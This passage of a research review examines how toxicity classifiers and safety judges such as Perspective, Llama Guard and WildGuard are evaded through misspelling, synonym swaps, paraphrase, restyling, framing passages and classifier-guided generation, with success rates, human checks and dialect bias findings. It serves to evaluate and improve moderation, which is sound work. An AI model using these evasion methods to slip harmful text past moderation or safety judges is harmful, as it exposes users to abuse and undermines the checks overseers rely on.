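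The targets were detectors of propaganda, false claims, rumours and extremely partisan news, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxicity classifiers. On news articles averaging 709 words, an older substitution attack used up all its queries without ever fooling the BERT detector. Submitting whole rephrasings fooled it for 30% of articles, while applying their edits gradually fooled it for 18.5%. For propaganda sentences the rates were 56% and 39%, but the whole rephrasings preserved meaning less well, scoring 0.54 on an automatic similarity measure, compared with 0.71 for the gradual edits.

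Two linguists also compared TREPAT's output with that of the best rival attack and preferred TREPAT's for preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of the cases they could decide. This comparison doesn't show whether either rewrite preserved meaning well enough. Przybyła and colleagues also warn that language models often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. This matters more for toxicity than for misinformation, because a paraphraser that softens an insult will lower its toxicity score without exposing any mistake in the classifier.

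Sources disagree on whether larger classifiers are harder to fool. *Optimus* (2025) cites work arguing that attacks built for older classifiers fail against classifiers based on large language models. Przybyła and colleagues found that detectors built on Gemma, a language model with two or seven billion parameters, were not necessarily more robust than BERT.

### Perspective on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text

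A language model can also write hateful text from scratch, and the wording varies from one model to another. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors in HateBench and compared the results by which model wrote the text. Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4. The F1 of OpenAI's moderation endpoint fell from 0.905 to 0.658, while TweetHate's barely changed, from 0.840 to 0.824.

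Perspective missed less hate speech from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5, and its F1 fell entirely because of false positives. This follows from the numbers reported by Shen and colleagues, although they conclude that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer models. F1 here is the average of two scores, one for hateful texts and one for harmless texts. Perspective passed only 46.3% of the 726 harmless texts from GPT-4, so an F1 of 0.621 is possible only if it caught about 98% of the 321 hateful ones. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives about 94%.

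Perspective's F1 on human-written comments was 0.679, also well below its score on GPT-3.5 text. Those comments came from a different dataset with its own annotators, so the gap may partly reflect how those annotators applied the label.

### Five attacks and a small human check

To test deliberate evasion, Shen and colleagues ran five attacks against each of three detectors, Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and TweetHate, using 120 hateful texts that all three had caught. DeepWordBug misspells important words, and TextBugger mixes misspellings with synonyms. PWWS substitutes synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus. TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced, substitutes words of similar meaning that suit the context. The fifth attack used BLOOMZ-3B, a fairly small language model, to paraphrase the text while keeping its meaning.

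Three of the researchers then checked a sample of the results. They counted a text as equivalently hateful if it was still hateful and still targeted the same group. Their figures make it possible to correct the success rates for lost labels:

$$\text{valid rate}=\text{evasion rate}\times\text{share of evading texts that stay toxic}$$

For example, an evasion rate of 60% with 75% still toxic gives a valid rate of 45%. Each cell in the HateBench table gives the evasion rate, the share that stayed hateful and their product, the valid rate.

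| Attack | Queries per text | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 82–126 | 78% × 76% = 59% | 73% × 88% = 64% | 76% × 81% = 61% |
| TextBugger | 131–194 | 85% × 85% = 72% | 83% × 89% = 74% | 78% × 100% = 78% |
| PWWS | 456–504 | 93% × 71% = 67% | 90% × 83% = 75% | 88% × 77% = 68% |
| TextFooler | 207–329 | 97% × 73% = 71% | 97% × 93% = 90% | 98% × 86% = 84% |
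| TextFooler, group names protected | not reported | 85% × 95% = 81% | 96% × 96% = 92% | 95% × 100% = 95% |
| Paraphrase | 11–19 | 82% × 35% = 29% | 94% × 44% = 42% | 83% × 39% = 33% |

The paraphrase attack got past OpenAI's endpoint 94% of the time with only 11 queries on average, but readers judged just 44.4% of the paraphrases they checked to be as hateful as the originals. The figure was 39.1% for TweetHate and 34.8% for Perspective. For the other attacks, 71.4% to 100% of the altered texts stayed hateful.

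When texts altered by the other attacks lost their label, it was mostly because the search had changed the name of the targeted group. Detectors give those names a lot of weight, so the search ranks them as important. Shen and colleagues reran TextFooler with the names protected. Fewer texts evaded the detectors, but the share of evasions that were real (the valid rate) rose against all three. On Perspective, the valid rate rose from 71% to 81% while the reported success rate fell from 97% to 85%, so success rate alone would favor the worse attack.

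These percentages are rough. The researchers sampled 30 texts for each attack and detector, and 34.8% appears to be 8 texts out of 23, so the true share could easily be between about 19% and 55%. The check is also stricter than a general toxicity check, because a rewrite that insults a different group fails it. Even so, word substitution clearly produced many real evasions, and most of the successful paraphrases in the check weren't equivalent to the originals.

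Part of the reason is selection. Suppose a paraphraser writes 100 versions of an insult, of which 80 keep the insult and 20 lose it. A good classifier flags 72 of the 80 insults and passes the other 8, along with the 20 harmless versions. Only 8 of the 28 versions that pass, or 29%, are insults, compared with 80% of the paraphraser's whole output. A better classifier passes fewer insults, so failed paraphrases make up a larger share of the apparent successes. A human check should therefore cover the texts that passed, since checking the whole output would overstate how many of them are still toxic.

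Shen and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated queries by training a local copy of each detector on its outputs for roughly 5,800 texts. They ran TextFooler against the copy and submitted each finished text to the real detector once. With the better copies, 47% of texts passed Perspective, 33% passed OpenAI's endpoint and 50% passed TweetHate. The altered texts differed more from the originals than in the direct attack on Perspective (an automatic similarity score of 0.80 versus 0.87), so the valid rates may be lower still.

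### Larger studies with human readers

The most thorough human studies of adversarial text use film and service reviews, which are labelled positive or negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Every altered review had fooled a classifier. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and the expected label to only 88.78% of the unaltered ones, so some of the disagreement was ordinary human error. Relative to the 88.78% baseline, about 81% of the labels survived the attacks.

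TextFooler's texts kept their label 86% of the time, which was not significantly worse than the originals. Texts from BAE and CLARE, which use a masked language model to fill gaps, kept theirs 55% of the time, barely better than chance when the label is either positive or negative. Changing more words didn't make a label less likely to survive, and one badly chosen word can change it, so limiting the number of changes offers little protection.

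Attack developers have tended to report higher figures than the independent study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), three annotators gave the original label to 85% of altered film reviews, against 71% for the same attack in the independent study. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports 94% for film reviews with candidates from PWWS, against 75% for PWWS in the independent study. Review length may explain part of the gap. The independent study used reviews of at most 50 words, and a single bad substitution does less damage in a longer review because it contains more evidence of the writer's opinion.

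Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked readers whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28, close to "not sure". In one altered film review, "riveting" had become "baffling". The researchers then raised the minimum similarity required for words and sentences until readers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

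Strict automatic limits reject many good rewrites as well as bad ones, so that fall doesn't mean that nearly all the earlier successes were invalid, and 5% to 15% is probably too low an estimate of what a careful attacker could achieve. But ToxicTrap's limit on sentence similarity is looser than the one Morris and colleagues settled on, and readers would probably reject some of the rewrites counted in its 98%.

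Reviews are also an easier case than insults. Readers can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a film even after an odd substitution, whereas toxicity varies by degree and by how many people object. If nine in ten raters object to the original and five in ten object to the rewrite, a majority label may hardly reflect the difference, even though the classifier's score should fall. A better check would be to have separate groups rate the two versions and then compare the average ratings, much as Kurita and colleagues did for misspellings.

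Researchers can also check that paraphrases share a meaning before any classifier scores them. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) compares the scores that guard models such as Llama Guard 3 give to different wordings of the same refusal or agreement, using hand-checked sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases. Because people wrote and checked the sentences beforehand, no search could favour those that had lost their meaning. The method would be harder to apply to insults, because rewording an insult often changes its severity.

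## Why does a change of style alter the verdict?

A style shift changes the tone, genre or format of a text but keeps its content. A writer can make a blunt insult courteous, or turn a list of instructions into a short story. Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used automatic style transfer to attack text classifiers and reported that it outperformed earlier attacks in many respects. Unlike the word-substitution searches, restyling doesn't have to start by querying the classifier. Rewriting a whole batch of texts in another genre may be enough to remove the features that the classifier associates with toxicity.

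### Cues that go with toxicity

A classifier trained on labelled comments uses whatever features separate the toxic ones from the harmless ones. Swear words, bluntness and the names of groups that people often insult all separate them fairly well.

A simple word-based classifier shows what follows. For each word $c$, it calculates how much more common the word is in toxic training comments than in harmless ones:

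$$r_c=\frac{P(c\mid\text{toxic})}{P(c\mid\text{harmless})}$$

The classifier scores a comment by multiplying the overall odds of toxicity by a ratio for each word, which compares how common the word is in toxic and harmless comments. Suppose that one training comment in ten is toxic, so the odds start at 1 to 9. "Idiots" is 40 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. "Left-handed" is three times as common in toxic comments, because people in this invented dataset mostly mention handedness to be rude about it. "Regrettably" is five times as common in harmless comments, and every other word has a ratio of 1.

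| Comment | Odds of toxicity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Left-handed people are idiots" | 1/9 × 3 × 40 = 13.3 | 93% |
| "Left-handed people are, regrettably, seldom clever" | 1/9 × 3 × 1/5 = 0.07 | 6% |
| "My left-handed cousin got married" | 1/9 × 3 = 0.33 | 25% |

The polite insult scores lower than the wedding announcement. A neural network can do better because it uses each word's context, but it is trained on the same comments, and ordinary training doesn't penalise a shortcut that works on those comments.

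Real datasets have similar imbalances. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences containing a neutral name for a minority group in HateXplain, a collection of short human-written posts. Annotators had labelled 85% of these sentences as hate speech.

The same study audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint. To find which words contributed to each mistake, the researchers masked different combinations of words and calculated each word's average effect on the score (its Shapley value). Words such as "gay" and "muslim" raised the hate scores of harmless sentences, while pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones.

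Perspective's error rates depended heavily on the style of the dataset. On ToxiGen, where the statements are machine-written and the hate is mostly implicit, it missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, where the hate is explicit, it missed 20.6% and flagged 42.3%. The threshold was part of the problem on ToxiGen. Perspective's AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements.

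### Veiled insults and friendly swearing

*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduces SASS, a benchmark for testing Perspective on toxicity that lacks the usual vocabulary. It has 250 texts of one or two sentences, 25 in each of ten categories. Eight categories are meant to be toxic, including sarcasm, blackmail and stereotyping. One contains harmless sentences that look toxic, and one contains neutral sentences.

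The three researchers rated every text without seeing each other's scores or Perspective's. They gave the sarcastic texts an average of 66.5%, against 33.7% from Perspective. For blackmail, the averages were 68.2% and 15.7%. Perspective scored the harmless sentences that looked toxic higher than the researchers did, with an average of 80.9% against their 5.4%. It rated all 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic, much as it had flagged harmless swearing by GPT-4 in HateBench.

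With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's F1 was 0.08 and its recall was 5%. Both scores are low partly because the researchers had selected 15 of the 25 texts in each toxic category for scoring below 0.5 on Perspective. They hadn't tested the other 80 supposedly toxic texts beforehand. A recall of 5% is about nine texts, so Perspective caught at most about nine of those 80. This is still a poor result, although the researchers wrote the 80 after learning what Perspective tended to miss.

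The human score is a bigger difficulty, because the researchers rated each text on the assumption that its writer meant harm and that the context made it worse. "You shouldn't think that way" counts as gaslighting under that rule, but many people who read it without context would see a mild disagreement. Perspective estimates how many readers would object, so its low score for that sentence may be about right.

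Piedras and colleagues also gave the texts to GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, with two labelled examples in the prompt, and it scored an F1 of 0.61 on SASS. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark, the gap shrank to 0.04 (0.52 for GPT-3, 0.48 for Perspective), so most of GPT-3's advantage on SASS probably arose because the test was built around Perspective's mistakes. SASS is decent evidence that Perspective relied on vocabulary, but it can't isolate the effect of style, because the veiled insults have no blunt versions for comparison.

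### The same reply as a list, a news item and a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Know Thy Judge* for safety judges, the models that grade replies in red-teaming. They tested Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma, and the classifier released with HarmBench, a benchmark for automated red-teaming. All four assess more kinds of harm than a toxicity classifier does, and most of the harmful replies in this kind of test are instructions or advice, not insults.

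Eiras and colleagues took 100 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to draw harmful replies from language models. Half were unsafe and half safe, according to the majority of three human annotators. The researchers had a language model, Mistral's Nemo, rewrite each reply as bullet points, as a formal news item and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the keywords. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. Agreement between the new and original labels was 1.0 for bullet points, 0.99 for news and 1.0 for stories.

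The table converts the published error rates into numbers of replies. Each cell gives the number of unsafe replies the judge missed, then the number of safe replies it flagged, both out of 50.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
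| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

The story format raised the number of unsafe replies the HarmBench classifier missed from 6 to 18, increasing its false negative rate by 0.24. ShieldGemma missed ten more and WildGuard five more. All three also flagged fewer safe replies, so the format made them more lenient overall rather than just less accurate. Llama Guard 3 changed only slightly, in the opposite direction.

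Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, so a list may look more like the harmful examples in a judge's training data, and a story may look less like them. Eiras and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

WildGuard's five extra misses could be chance, but the increases for the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma are too large for that. The stories may also have been less harmful than the originals. The annotators had only two labels, so a reply could lose detail and still be labeled unsafe. In the example that Eiras and colleagues print, the story keeps the named methods but obscures them with metaphor, which would probably make it less useful to someone trying to follow it. If a judge's criteria require usable detail, there is some reason for it to grade that version more leniently.

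### Replies left word for word unchanged

Zhou and colleagues removed this doubt by placing a fixed passage before or after each reply and leaving the reply itself unchanged. Their 600 replies, also from JailbreakBench, were half harmful answers and half refusals. Six kinds of framing made harmful replies sound safe, and three made refusals sound dangerous.

Eight judges graded every version. For harmful replies, the flip rate is

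$$P(\text{framed version judged safe}\mid\text{reply is unsafe and the judge first said so})$$

so each flip is a new mistake that appeared with the framing. Judges also contradict themselves at random. Zhou and colleagues therefore had most of them grade the unframed replies three times, and called the share of replies with inconsistent verdicts the judge's noise floor. It was 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini but 4.8% for DeepSeek's chat model, which is higher than any of that model's flip rates, so nothing can be concluded about how framing affects it.

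Five of the nine framings add only tone, through commentary that asserts nothing new about the reply. Pooled, they flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other language-model judge's. The most effective of the five flipped 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 14 towards "safe" and 5 towards "unsafe". That imbalance isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of framings tested.

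The other four framings add a claim, such as what the reply is or what it is for. Their pooled flip rate was 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4, but some single framings had much higher rates. One flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts (58 of 291), but no more than 3.5% of those from any of the other general chat models. A different framing flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The flip rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, also a guard model, never exceeded 1.2%, which is below its noise floor of 1.5%.

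Running the judge again doesn't help much. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the figure fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4's mistakes were even more consistent, and its verdict on 11.9% of the replies flipped in all three repeats.

How often framing flipped a verdict varied by subject. The framing that worked best on GPT-4o-mini flipped 46% of its verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 on malware. The framing that worked best on Llama Guard 4 also flipped none on malware. This fits an explanation based on learned cues, since a framing sentence blends into prose but doesn't change how program code looks. The samples per subject are small, though.

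Framing can also make a judge stricter. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful replies with a disclaimer in front that it had missed in their plain form. It may have treated the disclaimer as a sign that something dangerous followed. For the framings that made refusals sound dangerous, no language-model judge had a flip rate above 2.3%. A crude keyword program, included for comparison, reversed its verdict on all 287 refusals it had correctly passed.

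These results cover nine hand-written framings, and the general chat models among the judges were small or mid-sized. They show that some judges have specific blind spots that take little effort to exploit, but not how common such blind spots are or whether the strongest current models share them.

### Does an added claim count as style?

Zhou and colleagues concede that a change of style may not alter the verdict. A sentence that makes a claim about the reply changes what the whole message asserts, so a judge that takes it into account is arguably working correctly. If only tone counts as style, style alone had a small effect in this experiment.

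They argue that the harmful content is still there in full. Human annotators checked 100 of the flipped verdicts and confirmed that 90 were the judge's mistake. In the other ten, the benchmark had wrongly labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. One of the two annotators was an author of the study, and the independent one saw only 40 of the 145 items in the whole check.

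The defence seems right for harmful instructions, which work equally well whatever a preface says about them, but it is weaker for toxicity. If someone quotes an insult from an old newspaper to criticise it, the introduction changes how readers take the insult, and a good toxicity classifier should lower its score. The 19.9% therefore can't be applied to toxicity classifiers, because an added claim may change the correct answer. Testing those classifiers would require readers to rate the framed text as a whole.

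### Harmless dialect and reclaimed words

Classifiers that rely on cues also penalise people whose ordinary speech contains them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The bias came partly from the training labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect.

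The problem persists in models still in use. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in standard American English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. These differences could come from subject matter rather than dialect unless the two sets of texts say the same things.

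In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) converted ToxiGen statements into 60 language varieties, including ten English dialects produced by a program, while keeping the content the same. Three small language models then rated the statements. Dialect seemed to matter little, because the models' consistency across dialects averaged 96%. Their agreement with human ratings averaged only 49%.

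That 96% can hide unequal treatment of dialect speakers, because the measure only compares accuracy in the standard variety with accuracy in the dialect. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags ten harmless statements and misses ten toxic ones in standard English, but wrongly flags 18 and misses two in dialect. Its accuracy is the same, so it counts as perfectly consistent, even though dialect speakers get nearly twice as many false positives. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examined the two kinds of error separately in the text filters of image generators. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in dialect, and another missed toxic ones. The researchers also compared dialect with typing errors of similar size, to rule out that any unusual text would have the same effect.

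Sabadin and colleagues also measured both errors, using test sentences from HateCheck, a suite that pairs hateful with harmless uses of similar wording. The harmless sentences include reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense, and quotations of hate speech by people objecting to it. The hateful sentences contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. The results for English were:

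| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | none |
| Fine-tuned toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The toxicity classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones hardly better than chance, so no threshold would have made it work well. The larger guard models did much better. PolyGuard missed almost no hateful sentences, but only because it also flagged most of the harmless ones. Individual annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on the same sentences, though the English suite included only sentences on which most annotators agreed. The guard models were also built for a different task, assessing requests to a chatbot.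 Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems.

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, since the same word can express affection or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the group concerned. The systems' agreement with those annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one, so the slur alone seems to have been enough to trigger a flag.

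The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't include this assumption. Without it, some posts may well have been ambiguous.

### Changing the grading instructions

When a judge takes written instructions, rewording them is the easiest remedy to try. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a stricter rubric for the same replies, the share of its verdicts that the framing flipped fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The first rubric already included an instruction to grade content and not tone, and a warning about this type of disguise. The stricter one was shorter, and its only criterion was whether the reply contained specific, actionable harmful content.

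That is a large gain for a few changed sentences, but it comes from one rubric on one model, and nobody has established which part of the wording produced it. The stricter rubric was also slightly more vulnerable to a framing that made refusals sound dangerous, which flipped 2.3% of verdicts, compared with 0.4% under the first rubric.

Chance and Chang had more mixed results with reclaimed slurs. They added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for hostile ones, and they attribute the gain to this general drop. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests the model made some distinction, but a platform using the new policy would also let more real abuse through. Adding definitions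 to the prompt improved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. WildGuard's verdicts can't be adjusted this way.

The remedy may have worked better for Zhou and colleagues because the reply contained everything their judge needed, and the rubric only had to direct the judge's attention to it. Whether a slur is friendly often depends on who wrote it and to whom. Better instructions can't supply that information, so whoever runs the classifier has to provide it with the text or send the case to a person who knows the community.

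## Can generators find kinds of offence a classifier has not been trained on?

Misspelling, substitution, paraphrase and restyling all turn a known toxic text into another version of the same offence. Suppose a classifier passes "Left-handed people are, regrettably, unfit to hold office". If a generator writes the same sentence about teachers, pilots and judges, and those pass too, it has produced three more false negatives from the same weakness. If the classifier also passes the generator's threats phrased as concern, such as "It would be a shame if your bicycle vanished again", that is a second weakness. Attack success rate counts all these texts equally. A developer who retrains on the first kind may fix all of those errors and still not know that the classifier passes veiled threats.

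Whether a kind of offence counts as new depends on the list of categories used. A list with one heading for identity attacks groups mocking someone's religion with mocking someone's disability, while a more detailed list separates them.

### Steering a generator with the classifier's score

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, built one of the first large pipelines for generating text to fool a toxicity classifier. They wanted statements about 13 minority groups that were toxic without swear words or slurs, along with harmless statements about the same groups. For each group they collected 20 to 50 example sentences, taking the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 five examples at a time, and it added a sentence to the list. This produced 274,186 statements, 98.2% of them free of explicit language.

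A method called ALICE wrote 14,174 of these statements. It steps in while the language model is choosing each token, and ranks the candidates by

$$\lambda_L\log p_{LM}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i})+\lambda_C\log p_{CLF}(w_{0:i+1})$$

The first term is the language model's probability for the next token, given the text so far. The second is the classifier's probability for the wrong class, given the text including that token. The wrong class is "harmless" after toxic examples and "toxic" after harmless ones. Hartvigsen and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, which ranks tokens by the product of the two probabilities. A beam search keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step, up to a length of 30 tokens.

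Here is an invented case, in which the prompt contained rude examples and the sentence so far is "Left-handed people are":

| Next word | Language model | Classifier: harmless | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 20% | 5% | 0.010 |
| unreliable | 10% | 60% | 0.060 |
| artistic | 2% | 98% | 0.020 |

"Unreliable" wins because it is a likely continuation and the classifier doesn't lower its score much. But if the language model had given "artistic" a probability of 8%, that word would have won with a product of 0.078, and the insult would have become a compliment. Only the examples in the prompt keep the text toxic, so ALICE doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its intended label.

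Hartvigsen and colleagues took 62 toxic prompts and generated one statement from each with ALICE and one without. Human raters judged 67.7% of the statements generated without ALICE toxic, but only 40.3% of those generated with it, and the average rating fell from 3.75 to 2.97 on a five-point scale. Across these prompts and 63 harmless ones, HateBERT, the classifier ALICE was used against, misclassified 26.4% of the statements generated with ALICE and 16.8% of those generated without it.

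In a larger sample of 8,960 statements, ALICE's output was toxic more often than ordinary output, the reverse of the smaller comparison. Raters judged 66.9% of ALICE's statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 57.9% of the ordinary ones. Of the toxic statements, 59% of ALICE's fooled HateBERT, compared with 27% of the others. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 39% of ALICE's attempts at toxicity were both toxic and missed by HateBERT, compared with 16% without ALICE. The two methods used different prompts in this sample, so the smaller comparison is better evidence of ALICE's effect on a given prompt, though the larger one describes the dataset better. ALICE fooled HateBERT more often in both. The 94.5% in the paper's abstract is the share of statements rated toxic that raters also called hate speech.

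Researchers chose implicit hate as the category, picked the groups and supplied the examples, so ALICE searched for wording within that category. A newer generator of Chinese toxic text, described in *Harder to Defend* (2026), similarly aims to write variants that are hard to catch. After a training stage meant to make its output more indirect, human ratings of implicitness rose from 3.47 to 4.00 out of 5, and ratings of how likely the text was to evade moderation rose from 3.03 to 3.77.

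### A test for new categories

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, turned the search for new categories into a formal task. A generator receives a text $x$ with the correct label $y_x$ and writes a new text $u_x$. If $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{D}$ gives the set of categories a text belongs to, the new text has to meet three conditions:

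$$y_{u_x}=y_x,\qquad f(u_x)\neq y_{u_x},\qquad \hat{D}_{u_x}\supset\hat{D}_x$$

The new text must still be toxic, the classifier must misclassify it, and it must belong to at least one category that the original did not.

Lal and colleagues targeted Perspective's toxicity score. Their starting texts came from CivilComments, a public collection of forum comments that crowd workers had sorted into five overlapping categories: insults, identity attacks, obscenity, threats and sexually explicit comments. They held out one category at a time and gave each method 25 toxic comments from outside that category. They then measured how many of the resulting texts passed Perspective, how many fell into the held-out category, and how many did both.

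Seven methods were tested with identity attack as the held-out category. EDA makes random word-level edits, WordNet replacement swaps in synonyms, and CLARE blanks out words and fills the gaps. Polyjuice uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to make eight kinds of change, such as negating or reordering phrases. The other three methods use PaLM 2, a large Google model, with its safety filters switched off. One of them, "rewrite", prompts it to make the comment's toxicity harder to detect. Another, "self-refine", first prompts it to explain why the comment is toxic.

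| Method | Passed Perspective | Reached identity attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | 2.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| WordNet synonyms | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| CLARE | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Rewrite | 48.2% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-refine | 57.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Discover-adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

The method that was best at getting past Perspective was the worst at reaching the new category, which is unsurprising because its instructions did not include producing a different kind of offence. Lal and colleagues ran three of the methods (WordNet, Polyjuice and discover-adapt) on all five categories. The highest rate of achieving both goals was 5.4%, by Polyjuice on threats. Discover-adapt did best on identity attacks, insults and sexually explicit comments, and WordNet did best on obscenity, with 2%.

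### Naming the category first

Discover-adapt, Lal and colleagues' own method, has two steps. PaLM 2 first lists either five reasons why the starting comment is toxic or 25 kinds of toxicity likely to appear on a forum. It then rewrites the comment to fit one of the listed reasons or kinds while making the toxicity harder to detect. The method produced identity attacks 26% of the time with five kinds drawn from the forum list, 19.8% with the whole list, and 13.4% with reasons taken from the comment itself.

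Given the label "misogyny", the model successfully turned a jibe about somebody's political sympathies into an accusation that the person wanted women back in the kitchen. It commonly failed in two ways. Sometimes it merely paraphrased the comment. Given the label "angry", for example, it replaced a swear word with a milder one and changed nothing else. At other times it ignored the label, as when it was given "spamming" and wrote a new personal insult that was nothing like spam. Lal and colleagues point out that people would also struggle to adapt a comment to an unrelated kind of toxicity.

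"Discover" overstates what PaLM 2 did in the first step. It recalled categories that were missing from the 25 starting comments but that it had evidently learned about in training. The printed list of kinds begins with "threat" and includes racism, sexism, homophobia, ageism and several other prejudices that are identity attacks by definition. Even with these prejudices on the list, about three-quarters of PaLM 2's rewrites failed to reach the identity-attack category.

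Perspective's developers had clearly trained it on the held-out categories too, since it has separate scores for insults, threats and identity attacks. The experiment therefore measures whether a generator can move from one known kind of offence to another and evade a classifier trained on both. It may underestimate how often attacks would succeed in a category the classifier had never seen, because the classifier should be easier to evade there. It also doesn't test the harder problem of coming up with a category that nobody has listed.

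### How solid is the 5%?

PaLM 2 also labelled each text by category. On comments with known labels, split evenly between members and non-members of each category, its accuracy ranged from 76% for insults to 86% for sexually explicit comments. Swapping words for synonyms should rarely turn an insult into a threat, yet PaLM 2 placed between 10% and 34% of the WordNet texts in the held-out category, which suggests how much noise its labelling added. Some of these texts may come from comments that the crowd workers had mislabelled.

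Noise of that size could account for most of the "both" column. If a tenth of a method's texts got the category label by mistake, and 40% of all its texts passed Perspective, about 4% would meet both conditions by chance. PaLM 2 must also have missed some texts that belonged in the category, so the true rate could be above or below 5%.

The samples were small as well. Each figure is an average over ten random draws of 50 texts, so 5% means two or three texts per draw. Discover-adapt's 5.0% on identity attacks has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which is too large to separate it from Polyjuice's 2.8%. All the draws came from texts generated from the same 25 comments, so the variation between them doesn't measure how much the result would change with different starting comments. Discover-adapt's success rate against Perspective is 21.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.05, for both identity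 attacks and threats. The match may be a copying error.

The task's first condition is that the new text must still be toxic, but Lal and colleagues report no human check of this. They counted every text that passed Perspective as a success, which assumes that the rewriting never removed the offence. If half of the texts that passed had lost their offence, self-refine's 57.2% would fall to 28.6%. This problem affects the "both" figures less, since a text that really is a threat or an identity attack will usually be toxic too.

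Even allowing for these doubts, language models often got past Perspective but rarely reached a new category of offence. The gap between the two rates is too wide for label noise to explain, though the 5% figure is only a rough estimate for a model from 2023.

### Newer generators and the people who name the categories

No one seems to have repeated this test with a stronger generator. Recent systems write far more capable attacks, but mostly measure variety against a known list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty by distance from known prompts, and coverage by how many of six fixed threat categories an attack run reaches. A known attack reworded in unusual language can therefore score as novel, while finding a seventh category would not raise the coverage score. *Active Attacks* (2025) shows that its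 generator's prompts spread across a guard model's existing categories. One of these prompts, a request to insult a tourist with an injured wrist, is listed under sex-related crimes, so labelling mistakes can also make the prompts look more varied than they are. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model trained to attack other models found novel attacks, but acknowledges that people may find classes of attack the model missed.

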